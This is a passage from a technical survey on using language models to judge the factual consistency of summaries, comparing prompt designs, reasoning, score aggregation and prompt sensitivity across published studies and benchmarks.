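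### G-Eval: a rating and its weighted mean

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) builds its prompt from four parts. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) reprints the prompt for judging consistency.

1. The task description tells the model to rate one summary of a news article on one quality.
2. The criteria define consistency on a scale of 1 to 5. A consistent summary "contains only statements that are entailed by the source document".
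3. The evaluation steps tell the model to read the article for its main facts, check the summary for unsupported errors, and assign a score. A model wrote these steps itself after reading the first two parts.
4. The article and summary follow, with a form that asks for the score only.

Liu and colleagues call the steps a "chain of thought", a term that usually means reasoning about a particular item. In G-Eval, the model writes general steps before it receives any summary, and every prompt then includes the same steps.

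Taking the model's rating directly caused two problems. One digit often dominated, such as 3 on a five-point scale, and the model usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Many summaries therefore tied. G-Eval instead weights each possible rating $s_i$ by its probability:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

The probabilities below are invented for two summaries of the Charney article.

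| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely rating | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charney was ousted last year | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.05 |
| Charney was cleared last year | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.40 |

For the first summary, the mean is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.05. The most likely rating is 4 for both summaries, so comparing those ratings can't distinguish them. The mean also includes the less likely ratings, and the false summary has more of its probability on low ones.

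GPT-4 did not give users token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated each summary's mean rating by averaging 20 sampled ratings. In the example, each average would have a standard error of about 0.2. That is small enough to put these two summaries in the right order almost every time, but too large to separate summaries whose means differ by 0.1.

### What each part of G-Eval contributed

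The table gives the results for consistency on SummEval.

| Method | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.382 | 0.315 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-003 | 0.449 | – |
| G-Eval, text-davinci-003 | 0.386 | 0.318 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.507 | 0.425 |
| GPT-4, no weighted mean | 0.501 | 0.459 |
| GPT-4, no evaluation steps | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| GPT-4, no steps, task description or criteria | 0.421 | 0.344 |

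Removing the model-written steps lowered the Spearman correlation by 0.014. Removing the task description and criteria as well lowered it by another 0.072, so most of the benefit of the long prompt came from the parts people wrote.

With text-davinci-003, the likelihood score did better than asking the model for a rating, although Fu and colleagues used a random subset of the data. The gap was much larger for LLaMA-7B in the comparison with CoP. Asking for a rating worked well only with GPT-4.

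The weighted mean barely changed the Spearman correlation but lowered Kendall's tau. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to how tau treats ties. If a judge orders six of ten pairs correctly and ties the other four, tau-b, a common version that adjusts for ties, is 6/√(6 × 10), or 0.77. If a finer score keeps those six correct but orders two of the tied pairs correctly and two incorrectly, tau-b falls to (8 − 2)/10, or 0.60.

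Later work gives better evidence for the mean. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four models on pairs of answers with known human preferences. The mean was more accurate than the most likely judgment in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o rated each answer separately from 1 to 9, its most likely ratings tied on 17% of the pairs in one dataset, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those ties. Widening the scale to 99 points raised the share of ties to 20%. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that using the whole distribution of ratings usually works better than taking one rating, and that the best range of scores depends on the judge and the dataset.

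On QAGS, G-Eval did much better than likelihood scores on XSum but not on CNN/DailyMail.

| Method | QAGS-CNN, Pearson | QAGS-CNN, Spearman | QAGS-XSum, Pearson | QAGS-XSum, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.184 | 0.159 |
| G-Eval, text-davinci-003 | 0.477 | 0.516 | 0.211 | 0.406 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.631 | 0.685 | 0.558 | 0.537 |

On QAGS-XSum, where likelihood scores were weakest, G-Eval's Pearson correlation of 0.558 accounts for about 31% of the variation in human scores, compared with 3% for BARTScore. However, the prompt that Liu and colleagues give for detecting hallucinations is a yes-or-no question with no evaluation steps, so the QAGS results probably reflect GPT-4's ability more than the steps or the five-point scale.

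Stated ratings can also favour text from similar models, as likelihood scores do. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than human-written ones, even where human judges had preferred the human-written summary. Agreement among those judges was very low (an alpha of 0.07), so the comparison is only weak evidence of bias.

### Chiang and Lee: how to ask for the rating

Chiang and Lee tested variations of the G-Eval prompt with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), averaging 20 sampled ratings for each summary. These are the results for consistency on SummEval.

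| Prompt | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, with model-written steps | 0.370 | 0.286 |
| Score only | 0.328 | 0.185 |
| Open question | 0.476 | 0.334 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.473 | 0.337 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.537 | 0.340 |

The model-written steps helped with consistency, where the gain in Pearson correlation was statistically significant. But they lowered the correlation for fluency from 0.361 to 0.319 and made little difference to most qualities of dialogue. Chiang and Lee point out that the steps often just paraphrase the criteria.

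Requiring ChatGPT to reply with only a number did more harm. Another prompt asked how consistent the summary was with the source on a scale of 1 to 5, without restricting the form of the answer. ChatGPT still mostly replied with a single number, but the Pearson correlation was 0.148 higher than with the "scores only" prompt.

Asking for an explanation also raised agreement, even when the explanation came after the rating and so could not affect it. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easier to justify, and that such ratings are closer to human ones. For consistency, though, the open question did just as well without a request for an explanation, so dropping the "scores only" form may account for most of the gain.

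Asking the model to analyze a summary before rating it raised the Pearson correlation by a further 0.06 but hardly changed Kendall's tau. Chiang and Lee computed tau among the 16 summaries of each article and Pearson correlation over all 1,600 summaries. So the analysis may mainly make ratings more comparable between articles, which matters when a judge must apply the same cut-off to every article.

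The bare-number prompt was also sensitive to its wording and to the sampling temperature. When Chiang and Lee added an opening paragraph describing the model as a helpful, polite and honest assistant, its correlation for consistency was only 0.206, compared with 0.465 for rating then explaining and 0.493 for analysing first. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3, which makes the most likely answers even more likely, reduced the bare-number prompt's correlation from 0.370 to 0.290. This may be partly because low temperatures reduce the benefit of averaging. At 0.3, the means in the Charney example would be 4.14 and 3.84, less than half as far apart as before. But this is not the whole explanation, because the correlation was even lower at 0.7 (0.256).

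Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict the advice to analyse first. In their preference tests, the weighted mean did better without prior reasoning in 30 of 40 cases where models scored the answers. When a model did reason first, it wrote one explanation before giving its rating, and that explanation narrowed the range of likely ratings. Chiang and Lee sampled 20 separate analyses, so their average still reflected differences between the analyses. The tasks also differ, and neither study tested both procedures on consistency.

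Chiang and Lee could not reproduce G-Eval's published figures, even from the GPT-4 responses that Liu and colleagues had released. For consistency, Kendall's tau differed only slightly (0.419 against 0.425). A larger problem was that the published fluency prompt used a scale of 1 to 3, while the human annotators had used 1 to 5.

### Likelihood scores and stated ratings

A likelihood score measures how probable the summary's words are under the model, so computing it requires access to token probabilities. A stated rating is the model's answer to a question about the summary and can be read from the generated text alone.

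| What the judge uses | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of the summary | the probability of every token in a text the user supplies |
| One stated rating | text output only |
| Weighted mean from probabilities | the probabilities of the possible rating tokens in the output |
| Weighted mean from samples | text output only, with repeated sampling (20 ratings in G-Eval) |

All four options are available with open weights, but with a closed model they depend on what the provider returns. Fu and colleagues could compute likelihoods with GPT-3, but G-Eval had to sample from GPT-4. By 2025, Wang and colleagues could use the probabilities of GPT-4o's ratings directly.

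A likelihood score works even if the model cannot follow instructions, but a stated rating requires a model that can interpret the question and answer in a usable form. Chiang and Lee tried falcon-40b-instruct, which was the top open model on a public leaderboard at the time, but left it out because it could not follow the rating instructions well. A capable enough model, however, can give a high rating to a clumsy but supported sentence, because the prompt can include a direct question about support.

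## Two 2023 studies of yes-or-no prompts that disagree about reasoning

Using a G-Eval rating to accept or reject a summary requires a cut-off. A simpler prompt asks the model to answer yes or no to whether the source supports the summary. Two 2023 studies tested such prompts on ChatGPT, with and without having the model reason about the summary in its answer. On SummEval, reasoning helped a good deal in one study and hurt in the other.

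### The prompts

Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of ChatGPT. Their prompt asks whether the summary is consistent with the article, and defines consistent as meaning that the article supports all the information in the summary. The direct version asks for a yes or no, while the reasoning version asks the model to explain its reasoning step by step and then answer. They ran both on the six SummaC datasets. They also tried adding worked examples, but gave up because the results changed with the number, order and labels of the examples.

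Chen, Gao and He (2023), in *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Summaries with Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two other OpenAI models (text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002) and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. Their main data came from SummEval, XSumFaith and XSumSota, a set of 200 test summaries written by BART and T5 models. They compared three prompts.

1. The direct prompt asks whether the statement can be inferred from the document, yes or no.
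2. The reasoning prompt asks the same question, but tells the model to look for supporting evidence in the document first and then answer.
3. The sentence-by-sentence prompt numbers the sentences of the summary and asks for a yes or no on each.

In one example, the article says that Inoki, a politician, founded New Japan Pro Wrestling. The summary says that the video game "Space Invaders" founded it, then correctly says that Inoki has appeared in American wrestling. With the direct prompt, the model answered "No". With the reasoning prompt, it first named Inoki as the founder and then answered "No". With the third prompt, it answered "No" for the summary's first sentence and "Yes" for the second, which also shows where the error is.

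### Opposite results on SummEval

The table gives balanced accuracy on SummEval, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Study | Model | Direct | Reasoning | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | ChatGPT | 76.5 | 83.3 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | ChatGPT | 65.3 | 59.9 | 83.3 |
| | text-davinci-003 | 81.5 | 62.2 | 83.4 |
| | code-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 56.1 | 76.6 |
| | Flan-T5 | 85.2 | 67.7 | 70.9 |

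Reasoning raised ChatGPT's score by 6.8 points in one study and lowered it by 5.4 in the other. In the latter study, it also lowered the scores of the other three models, two of them by more than 17 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that judging consistency takes less reasoning than the numerical and symbolic problems on which step-by-step prompts had done well.

Their own XSum results don't fit that explanation very well. The same reasoning prompt raised ChatGPT's score from 67.5 to 69.7 on XSumFaith and from 63.3 to 70.1 on XSumSota. Text-davinci-003 gained 6.5 points on XSumFaith but lost 8.6 on XSumSota. Luo and colleagues saw ChatGPT's score fall slightly on XSumFaith, from 64.7 to 63.1. SummEval and XSumFaith are the only datasets on which both studies compared direct and reasoning prompts for ChatGPT, and the studies disagree on both. Luo and colleagues found that reasoning helped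 on SummEval and hurt on XSumFaith, while the other study found the reverse.

Sentence-by-sentence checking gave ChatGPT a much larger gain, from 65.3 to 83.3. SummEval's summaries usually have several sentences, and a single unsupported one is easy to miss when the rest are fine. (The prompt makes no difference on XSum, where each summary is one sentence.) But Flan-T5 lost 14.3 points with the same prompt. One possible reason is that false alarms accumulate across sentences. If a judge wrongly rejects one supported sentence in ten, and a summary passes only if all its sentences do, about 27% of fully supported three-sentence summaries will fail.

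### Chance, data splits and model versions

SummEval has few inconsistent summaries, so changing a judge's answers on a handful of them moves the score a lot. The test split used by Chen and colleagues has 719 consistent summaries and 79 inconsistent ones. Each inconsistent summary is worth 0.63 points of balanced accuracy, so different answers on nine of them could produce the whole 5.4-point loss. If the reasoning prompt changed the answers on about 20 inconsistent summaries, the standard error of the change would be about 2.8 points. Chance could then account for a fair amount of either study's result, but it is unlikely to explain all of the 12.2-point gap between them, which is about three times the gap's own standard error.

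The data splits are also unlikely to explain the disagreement. Both come from SummEval, and about 90% of the summaries in each are consistent. Each study compared its prompts on the same summaries, so a harder split should lower its scores both with and without reasoning.

The model version is a more likely explanation for the disagreement. Chen and colleagues identify their model only as ChatGPT, which OpenAI updated several times. *SIFiD* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reran the two prompts from Luo and colleagues on the SummaC sets with a later version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, and with GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows how many points the reasoning prompt added or took away.

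| Set | GPT-3.5, version 0301 | GPT-3.5, version 1106 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | +11.0 | +5.3 | −0.7 |
| XSumFaith | −1.6 | −5.3 | +5.4 |
| Polytope | +4.5 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| FactCC | +4.8 | +7.8 | −1.8 |
| SummEval | +6.8 | −4.0 | −1.8 |
| FRANK | +1.7 | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| Average | +4.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 |

On SummEval, reasoning lowered the score of the later GPT-3.5 version by 4.0 points, although it had raised the earlier version's score by 6.8 with the same wording. The later version's direct answers were already better (81.4 against 76.5), which left less room for reasoning to improve them. This comparison is the best evidence on why the studies disagree, because it shows that a new version of the model can reverse the effect by itself. The test is imperfect, though, because the studies may have read the model's responses differently. Yang and colleagues counted any response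 containing "Yes" as a judgment of consistency, a method more likely to misread responses that include a paragraph of reasoning.

### Different instructions, and answers that came first

The two reasoning prompts also give different instructions. Luo and colleagues let the model reason freely, while Chen and colleagues tell it to look for *supporting* evidence. If the summary is unsupported, a model that has to produce evidence may quote a passage on the same topic and then answer yes. For the claim "Charney was cleared by a court", it could quote the sentence about the San Francisco court filing. The model would then miss more errors, but the published SummEval scores for the reasoning prompt don't separate missed errors from false alarms.

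Luo and colleagues found that ChatGPT often gave its conclusion before its explanation, even though they had prompted it to do the reverse. In those cases, any improvement must come from the different wording of the prompt, as with Chiang and Lee's prompt for a rating followed by an explanation. Chen and colleagues used an evidence-first format, which makes it less likely that the model answered before reasoning. Their study is therefore probably the better test of reasoning itself, at least for that one instruction.

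The scoring rule may also have contributed. Luo and colleagues counted "partially consistent" and "mostly consistent" as inconsistent. Prompting a model to reason gives it more opportunity to produce hedged answers like these, which could raise the score. Suppose the reasoning prompt changed the answer from "yes" to "mostly consistent" for ten of SummEval's 80 or so inconsistent summaries and ten of its 770 consistent ones. Balanced accuracy would rise by ½(10/80 − 10/770), or 5.6 points, even if the model were no better at finding errors.

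Worked examples can also remove the conflict. When Chen and colleagues added one consistent and one inconsistent example to the prompt, ChatGPT scored 68.9 with the direct question and 68.5 with reasoning. But Flan-T5's loss from reasoning grew to 26.1 points.

The available evidence therefore shows that the model version matters and that the data split is an unlikely explanation. It cannot separate the effect of the instruction from those of answer order and scoring, because all three differ between the studies. Separating them would require running both instructions on the same model version and the same summaries, and recording which responses gave the answer first.

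### Errors that ChatGPT overlooked

With the reasoning prompt, ChatGPT recognized more than 95% of the consistent summaries in five of the six SummaC sets, but it missed many of the inconsistent ones. If it accepted at least 95% of the consistent summaries, its balanced accuracies imply that it caught at most about 72% of the inconsistent ones in SummEval, 54% in CoGenSumm and 28% in Polytope. The prompt would therefore be a poor choice for filtering out bad summaries.

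Luo and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT relied on how closely the summary's words matched the article's. XSumFaith, the exception among the six sets, supports this to some extent. Its summaries copy much less from the articles, and ChatGPT was more inclined to answer "inconsistent" on them.

In one example from Luo and colleagues, an article reports that customers receiving welfare payments provided half of the income of Radio Rentals, an Australian company. The summary drops the words "half of", which attributes all of the income to these customers. ChatGPT accepted the summary despite this small change when asked a yes-or-no question. When it was shown the same summary next to a correct one and asked which was more consistent, it chose the correct one and noted that the other left out the proportion.

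ChatGPT also did well on all of Rank19, the set of 373 sentence pairs that this example resembles. It chose the correct sentence in 85.2% of them, compared with about 84% for both people and BARTScore without added phrases. The standard error is nearly two points, so these scores are effectively equal. Comparing two sentences is easier than checking a single summary because the sentences differ in only a few words, which shows the judge where to look. BARTScore showed the same gap between pairs and single summaries.

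In a third task, ChatGPT rated consistency from 1 to 10, with instructions to give 10 to a summary containing only supported statements. The only claim in one summary was that the football pundit Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. Three experts had each given this summary 5 out of 5 for consistency, but ChatGPT gave it 1 out of 10 because it left out the background to the dispute and Merson's later praise for Townsend.

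Chen and colleagues had noticed something similar while writing their prompts. When an instruction used the word "summary", models tended to judge the text's general quality as a summary, so the researchers wrote "statement" instead. This precaution seems sensible for ratings but probably matters less for yes-or-no questions, since Luo and colleagues used "summary" throughout and ChatGPT still accepted nearly all the consistent summaries.

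### Polytope: a prompt that matches the labels

Polytope's annotators recorded omissions and unnecessary additions as well as inaccuracies, and SummaC counts summaries with any of these problems as inconsistent. SummEval's definition of consistency, however, does not penalize omissions. Chen and colleagues left Polytope out of their study because of this difference.

Yang and colleagues rewrote the prompt to fit the labels instead. They told the model to answer "No" if the summary leaves out a key point, includes an irrelevant detail from the article, or contains information that the article does not support, and "Yes" otherwise. GPT-4 Turbo's balanced accuracy on Polytope rose from 60.9 to 66.0.

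The score improved because the new prompt changed what the model was asked to judge. Under this prompt, "Charney founded the company" should get a "No" because it leaves out that he lost his job, even though the article fully supports the sentence. The model now agrees better with Polytope's labels but judges factual consistency worse, which the score alone does not show. The same thing can happen less visibly on any dataset whose annotators followed their own rule, for example about whether true background knowledge counts as an error.

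The size of the gain is uncertain because only about 42 of the 634 test summaries count as consistent. Each is worth 1.2 points, so different answers on four or five of them could account for the whole increase. GPT-3.5's score fell from 57.9 to 41.0, well below chance. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to its weaker understanding of prompts. The prompt's wording may also have lowered the score. It opens with a question about whether the summary has any problems, so "yes" is the natural answer when it does, but it ends with an instruction to answer "No" in that case. Reversing all of GPT-3.5's answers would have raised its score to 59.0.

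Yang and colleagues mainly proposed shortening the article before giving it to the model. Their program scores each article sentence for relevance to the summary, using either an entailment model or a measure of similarity in meaning, and keeps the high-scoring sentences and their neighbours. This removed more than 60% of the text. GPT-4 Turbo's average over the six sets rose from 78.8 to 79.9, but only because of Polytope, where its score rose from 66.0 to 74.4 with the entailment model. The Polytope gain is odd because removing the parts of an article that a summary doesn't mention should make omissions harder to spot. With the full article, the model may have found some omission in almost every summary.

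### Does reasoning help newer models?

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The results of testing these reasoning models on factual consistency are more favourable than those from 2023, but still mixed.

In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) gave G-Eval's prompts to reasoning models and to similar models not trained to reason. The table shows Kendall's tau between each model's scores and human ratings of consistency on SummEval. The three models with names starting with "R1" are smaller open models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

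| Reasoning model | Tau | Counterpart | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.565 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.331 |
| R1 Qwen 32B | 0.540 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.449 |
| R1 Llama 70B | 0.228 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.293 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 0.251 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.312 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.242 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.430 |

Reasoning is associated with better agreement in two pairs and worse agreement in three. The o3-mini pair is the least informative, because OpenAI has not said how the two models are related, so Larionov and colleagues had to guess at the match. But changing o3-mini's reasoning effort setting made almost no difference (0.237 at low effort and 0.242 at high).

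*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the yes-or-no judgments of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B with those of versions trained on R1's reasoning. On 1,590 claims from 14 datasets, including several datasets of summaries, this training raised macro-F1 from 78.1 to 81.7 for Llama and from 81.2 to 82.9 for Qwen.

Their work on the labels may matter more for the 2023 disagreement. They checked by hand the items where a language model gave a well-argued answer that contradicted the human label. In their sample of CNN/DailyMail summaries, the number labelled as unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after they corrected mistakes and removed ambiguous cases. The procedure favours the models somewhat, because nobody rechecked the labels that all the models agreed with. Even so, the result suggests that label errors could distort scores on SummEval, where about 80 summaries labelled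 inconsistent determine half the score. If 20 of those were really consistent, a perfect judge would get a balanced accuracy of only 87.5%, and a prompt that made a model more accurate could lower its score.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), the most direct recent comparison, keeps the prompt the same and turns reasoning on or off. It asks models to list the unsupported passages in a text, which is harder than answering yes or no. On summaries, reasoning raised F1 from 0.471 to 0.495 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.306 to 0.457 for Qwen3-4B. For OLMo-3-7B, which has separate versions with and without reasoning, F1 rose from 0.422 to 0.442. Qwen3-4B gained the most because without reasoning it marked far too much text as unsupported. On error-free texts of all kinds, where the right answer is an empty list, reasoning raised its average score from 0.13 to 0.67.

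*SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports results in the same direction for two Qwen3 models on another set of summaries. The reasoning versions scored 47.0 and 46.9, against 43.4 and 35.1 for the ordinary ones. Reasoning may be more useful for this task than for a yes-or-no answer, because the model has to go through the text piece by piece to produce the list.

*CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model should follow a set procedure when it reasons. Its instructions combine the two ideas of Chen and colleagues. The model splits a claim into smaller ones and looks in the source for evidence that supports or contradicts each one, if there is any. It accepts the claim only if the source supports every part. With the comparison prompt, the models also reason but choose their own procedure. The table gives accuracy on 500 sentences from summaries of interviews,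 half of them supported.

| Model | Type | Own reasoning | Set procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | ordinary | 78.6 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary | 77.8 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ordinary | 79.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ordinary | 78.6 | 78.2 |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 70.2 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 80.2 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 78.4 | 80.4 |

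The procedure lowered the score of every ordinary model and raised that of every reasoning model. With 500 items, a change of one or two points could be due to chance, so only the results for Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 are clear. When DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in its own way, it scored lower than DeepSeek-V3, although it scored higher on SummEval, and the procedure brought their scores level.

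Eliav and colleagues also read the reasoning of two models on 20 of these sentences. QwQ-32B found the right passage, or recognized that there was none, for 55% of the smaller claims without the procedure and 97% with it. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 73% to 100%. The sample is small, but it suggests that these models often skip the search for evidence unless the prompt asks for it. Splitting the claim seems to matter less. In a smaller test that added the steps one at a time, splitting alone barely changed the average accuracy of the eight models (68.3%, against 68.8% without it). Accuracy rose to 72.3% only once the models also had to say whether the source contradicted each part or did not address it.

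## Searching over many prompts: how much wording matters

Each of these studies compared only a few prompts, so it is hard to tell whether their results would hold with different wording. Leiter and Eger (2024), in *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs*, tested 720 prompts on seven open models without fine-tuning. They found that each model worked best with a particular answer format, which was fairly stable, while the effect of the request's tone was harder to predict.

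### The Eval4NLP competition

PrExMe grew out of a competition that Leiter, Opitz and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models*. Teams had to score translations and summaries using six permitted open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They could change the prompts, combine models and choose how to extract a score, but they could not fine-tune the models.

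The practice data came from SummEval, whose four ratings were averaged into one score. The test set had 671 summaries of new Wikipedia text, and their human scores also combine several qualities. Unsupported content directly lowers a summary's score by at most 5 points on a scale from about −25 to 54, though it also earns no points for relevance. The results therefore concern general quality much more than factual consistency.

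*Which is better?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes the entry that came first for summaries among the smaller models. The paper compares a short prompt, the guidelines that SummEval's human annotators used, and G-Eval's prompt. The model gave either one overall rating or four separate ones, which a program averaged. The table gives Kendall's tau on 1,280 SummEval summaries.

| Prompt | Orca 7B | Orca 13B | Platypus2 70B |
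|---|---|---|---|
| Short, one rating | 0.250 | 0.304 | 0.396 |
| Short, four ratings | 0.275 | 0.389 | 0.408 |
| Human guidelines, one rating | 0.309 | 0.434 | 0.426 |
| Human guidelines, four ratings | 0.347 | 0.447 | 0.435 |
| G-Eval, one rating | 0.265 | 0.358 | 0.438 |
| G-Eval, four ratings | 0.286 | 0.384 | 0.404 |

The choice of prompt changed the 13-billion-parameter model's tau by up to 0.143, but the largest model's by only 0.042. With the right prompt, the smaller model did as well as the largest. Adding a worked example to the smaller model's best prompt lowered its tau from 0.447 to between 0.369 and 0.413.

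The labels may have affected the scores as much as the prompt did. Kim and colleagues report a tau of 0.502 for their 13-billion-parameter entry on the test set, but the official ranking gives 0.633. In between, the organizers dropped 154 summaries that annotators had labelled before clearing up some misunderstandings, and this may explain much of the difference.

### The PrExMe grid

Leiter and Eger built each prompt from three parts.

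- The base prompt asks for a score directly, asks the model to think step by step first, or asks it to describe its emotions and then think step by step.
- The task description asks for a judgment of quality in one of 24 tones, including neutral, polite, curious and threatening.
- The output format is one of ten, such as 0 or 1, −100 to 100, or a choice of "bad", "neutral" and "good".

This makes 3 × 24 × 10 = 720 templates. A program filled each one with each of 1,320 texts (320 SummEval summaries and 1,000 translations) and ran the results on seven models, which gave 6,652,800 prompts but only 720 different wordings. In 12.7% of cases the output contained no usable score, and the template's average score was used instead.

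In a second phase, Leiter and Eger tested nine of the best prompts on other data. The table shows the highest Kendall's tau each model reached on summaries. Seahorse is a multilingual dataset.

| Model | SummEval, 320, all 720 prompts | SummEval, other 1,280, nine prompts | Wikipedia, nine prompts | Seahorse, nine prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platypus2 70B | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.549 | 0.448 |
| Orca 13B | 0.468 | 0.428 | 0.518 | 0.377 |
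| Llama 3 70B | 0.442 | 0.252 | 0.438 | 0.312 |
| Tower 13B | 0.375 | 0.194 | 0.409 | 0.257 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.334 | 0.284 | 0.412 | 0.200 |
| Nous 13B | 0.225 | 0.155 | 0.255 | 0.123 |
| BARTScore | 0.155 | 0.140 | 0.421 | 0.069 |

The seventh model, Mixtral, scored 0.365 in the first phase and was not included in the second. Even with its best prompt, the weakest model reached less than half of Platypus2's correlation on SummEval, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt's wording. These are maximum scores, so a typical prompt would do worse.

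In the first phase, the models' best prompts scored between 0.201 and 0.364 on translations. XCOMET, a metric trained to rate translations, beat the prompts on nearly all the translation sets, but its correlation on the 320 summaries was −0.069.

### Which choices were stable

To see what worked best for each model, Leiter and Eger looked at the top 2% of prompts for each task. Word labels appeared in 90.2% of the top prompts for Llama 3 70B and 80.4% for Tower, but only 21.7% for Platypus2 and 8% for Orca. The last two models share some training data, which may be why both did better with numbers. Tower reasoned first in 86.2% of its top prompts, whereas four of the other models rarely did so in theirs.

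Some of these preferences carried over to new data. Between two translation sets, the share of each base prompt among the top prompts changed by less than 12%. Leiter and Eger also ranked the ten output formats by median correlation, then switched from direct scoring to step-by-step reasoning and ranked them again. The two rankings had a tau of 0.65, so about 82% of pairs of formats stayed in the same order. The ranking of tones was less stable. A format's median result predicted its future performance better than its best result did.

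Small format changes could also change how the models ranked. Replacing a 0–100 scale with one from −100 to 100 had little effect, but replacing "bad", "neutral" and "good" with "catastrophic", "indifferent" and "marvelous" changed the ranking a lot, possibly because some models rarely output the extreme words and label nearly everything "indifferent", which leaves most summaries tied.

PrExMe varied how the prompt asked for a judgment of quality but kept the definition of quality the same. Changing the criterion can have a more predictable effect. Valjakka and colleagues found that nearly all the judges they tested were less likely to flag correct answers when the prompt asked about factual correctness rather than support from the reference. A shortened version of the factual correctness prompt worked just as well. Chiang and Lee found that the mismatch between the scale and criteria in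 G-Eval's fluency prompt significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings when ChatGPT analysed each summary before rating it.

### How stable ratings can give unstable correlations

Two studies of SummEval seem to conflict on how much the prompt matters. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) compared four prompts. The table gives Spearman correlations for consistency, first across the summaries of each article and then across the average scores of the 16 summarization systems.

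| Prompt | Within articles | Between systems |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.435 | 0.833 |
| With definitions | 0.471 | 0.786 |
| With definitions and steps | 0.338 | −0.149 |
| With a system message to act as an annotator | 0.414 | 0.007 |

Only the definitions helped, and only within articles. The between-system figures vary widely, but each is based on just 16 averages. Most SummEval summaries are fully consistent, so many of these averages are close together and small changes can reorder them.

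Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*, found that ratings from Google's Gemini 1 were fairly stable across four prompts: a plain one, one with a definition, one with two worked examples and one asking for step-by-step reasoning. They treated each prompt's ratings as a separate annotator's and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.63 for consistency and 0.71 to 0.78 for the other three qualities.

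Agreement with the human experts on consistency was much worse, with alphas from −0.37 to −0.14. (Alpha cannot fall below −0.33 with the four raters the paper describes, so the calculation may have been different.) Alpha also falls when a judge is consistently harsher than people, while correlation does not. The ratings were much less stable when the prompt falsely said that an expert had given the summary a rating from the wrong end of the scale, and only 31% of consistency ratings stayed the same.

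Ratings can stay similar across prompts while their correlation with human labels changes, because the correlation depends heavily on the few inconsistent summaries. Suppose people label 10 of 100 summaries inconsistent, and the model flags ten summaries with each of two prompts. With the first prompt, it flags eight of the inconsistent summaries and two consistent ones. With the second, it flags four of those eight and six consistent ones, including the same two. The judgments match on 92 summaries, and alpha between the two prompts is 0.56. But the correlation with the human labels is 0.78 for the first prompt and only 0.33 for the second. Conversely, a prompt that lowers every rating by one point changes all the ratings but not the correlation.

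More recent models are still sensitive to wording, though less so on this kind of task. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models five wordings of each judging prompt. Agreement between wordings (Fleiss' kappa) averaged 0.69 for groundedness (whether evidence supports an answer), ranging from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5, and 0.28 for open-ended answer quality. For comparison, repeating the same prompt gave 0.89, and people following the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

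Rewording the prompts seldom helped much. On three other datasets, the best of the five wordings correlated with human scores at 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49, compared with 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 for the original prompts. Combining the judgments from several wordings made them more stable but required extra model calls.

### Writing criteria from human labels

A program can also search for better prompts. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang et al., 2023) introduces AutoCalibrate, which uses human labels to write the scoring criteria. The method needs no gradients, so it works with closed models.

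1. It shows GPT-4 a few labelled examples and asks what scoring criteria would explain the labels. It repeats this with different examples to get varied drafts.
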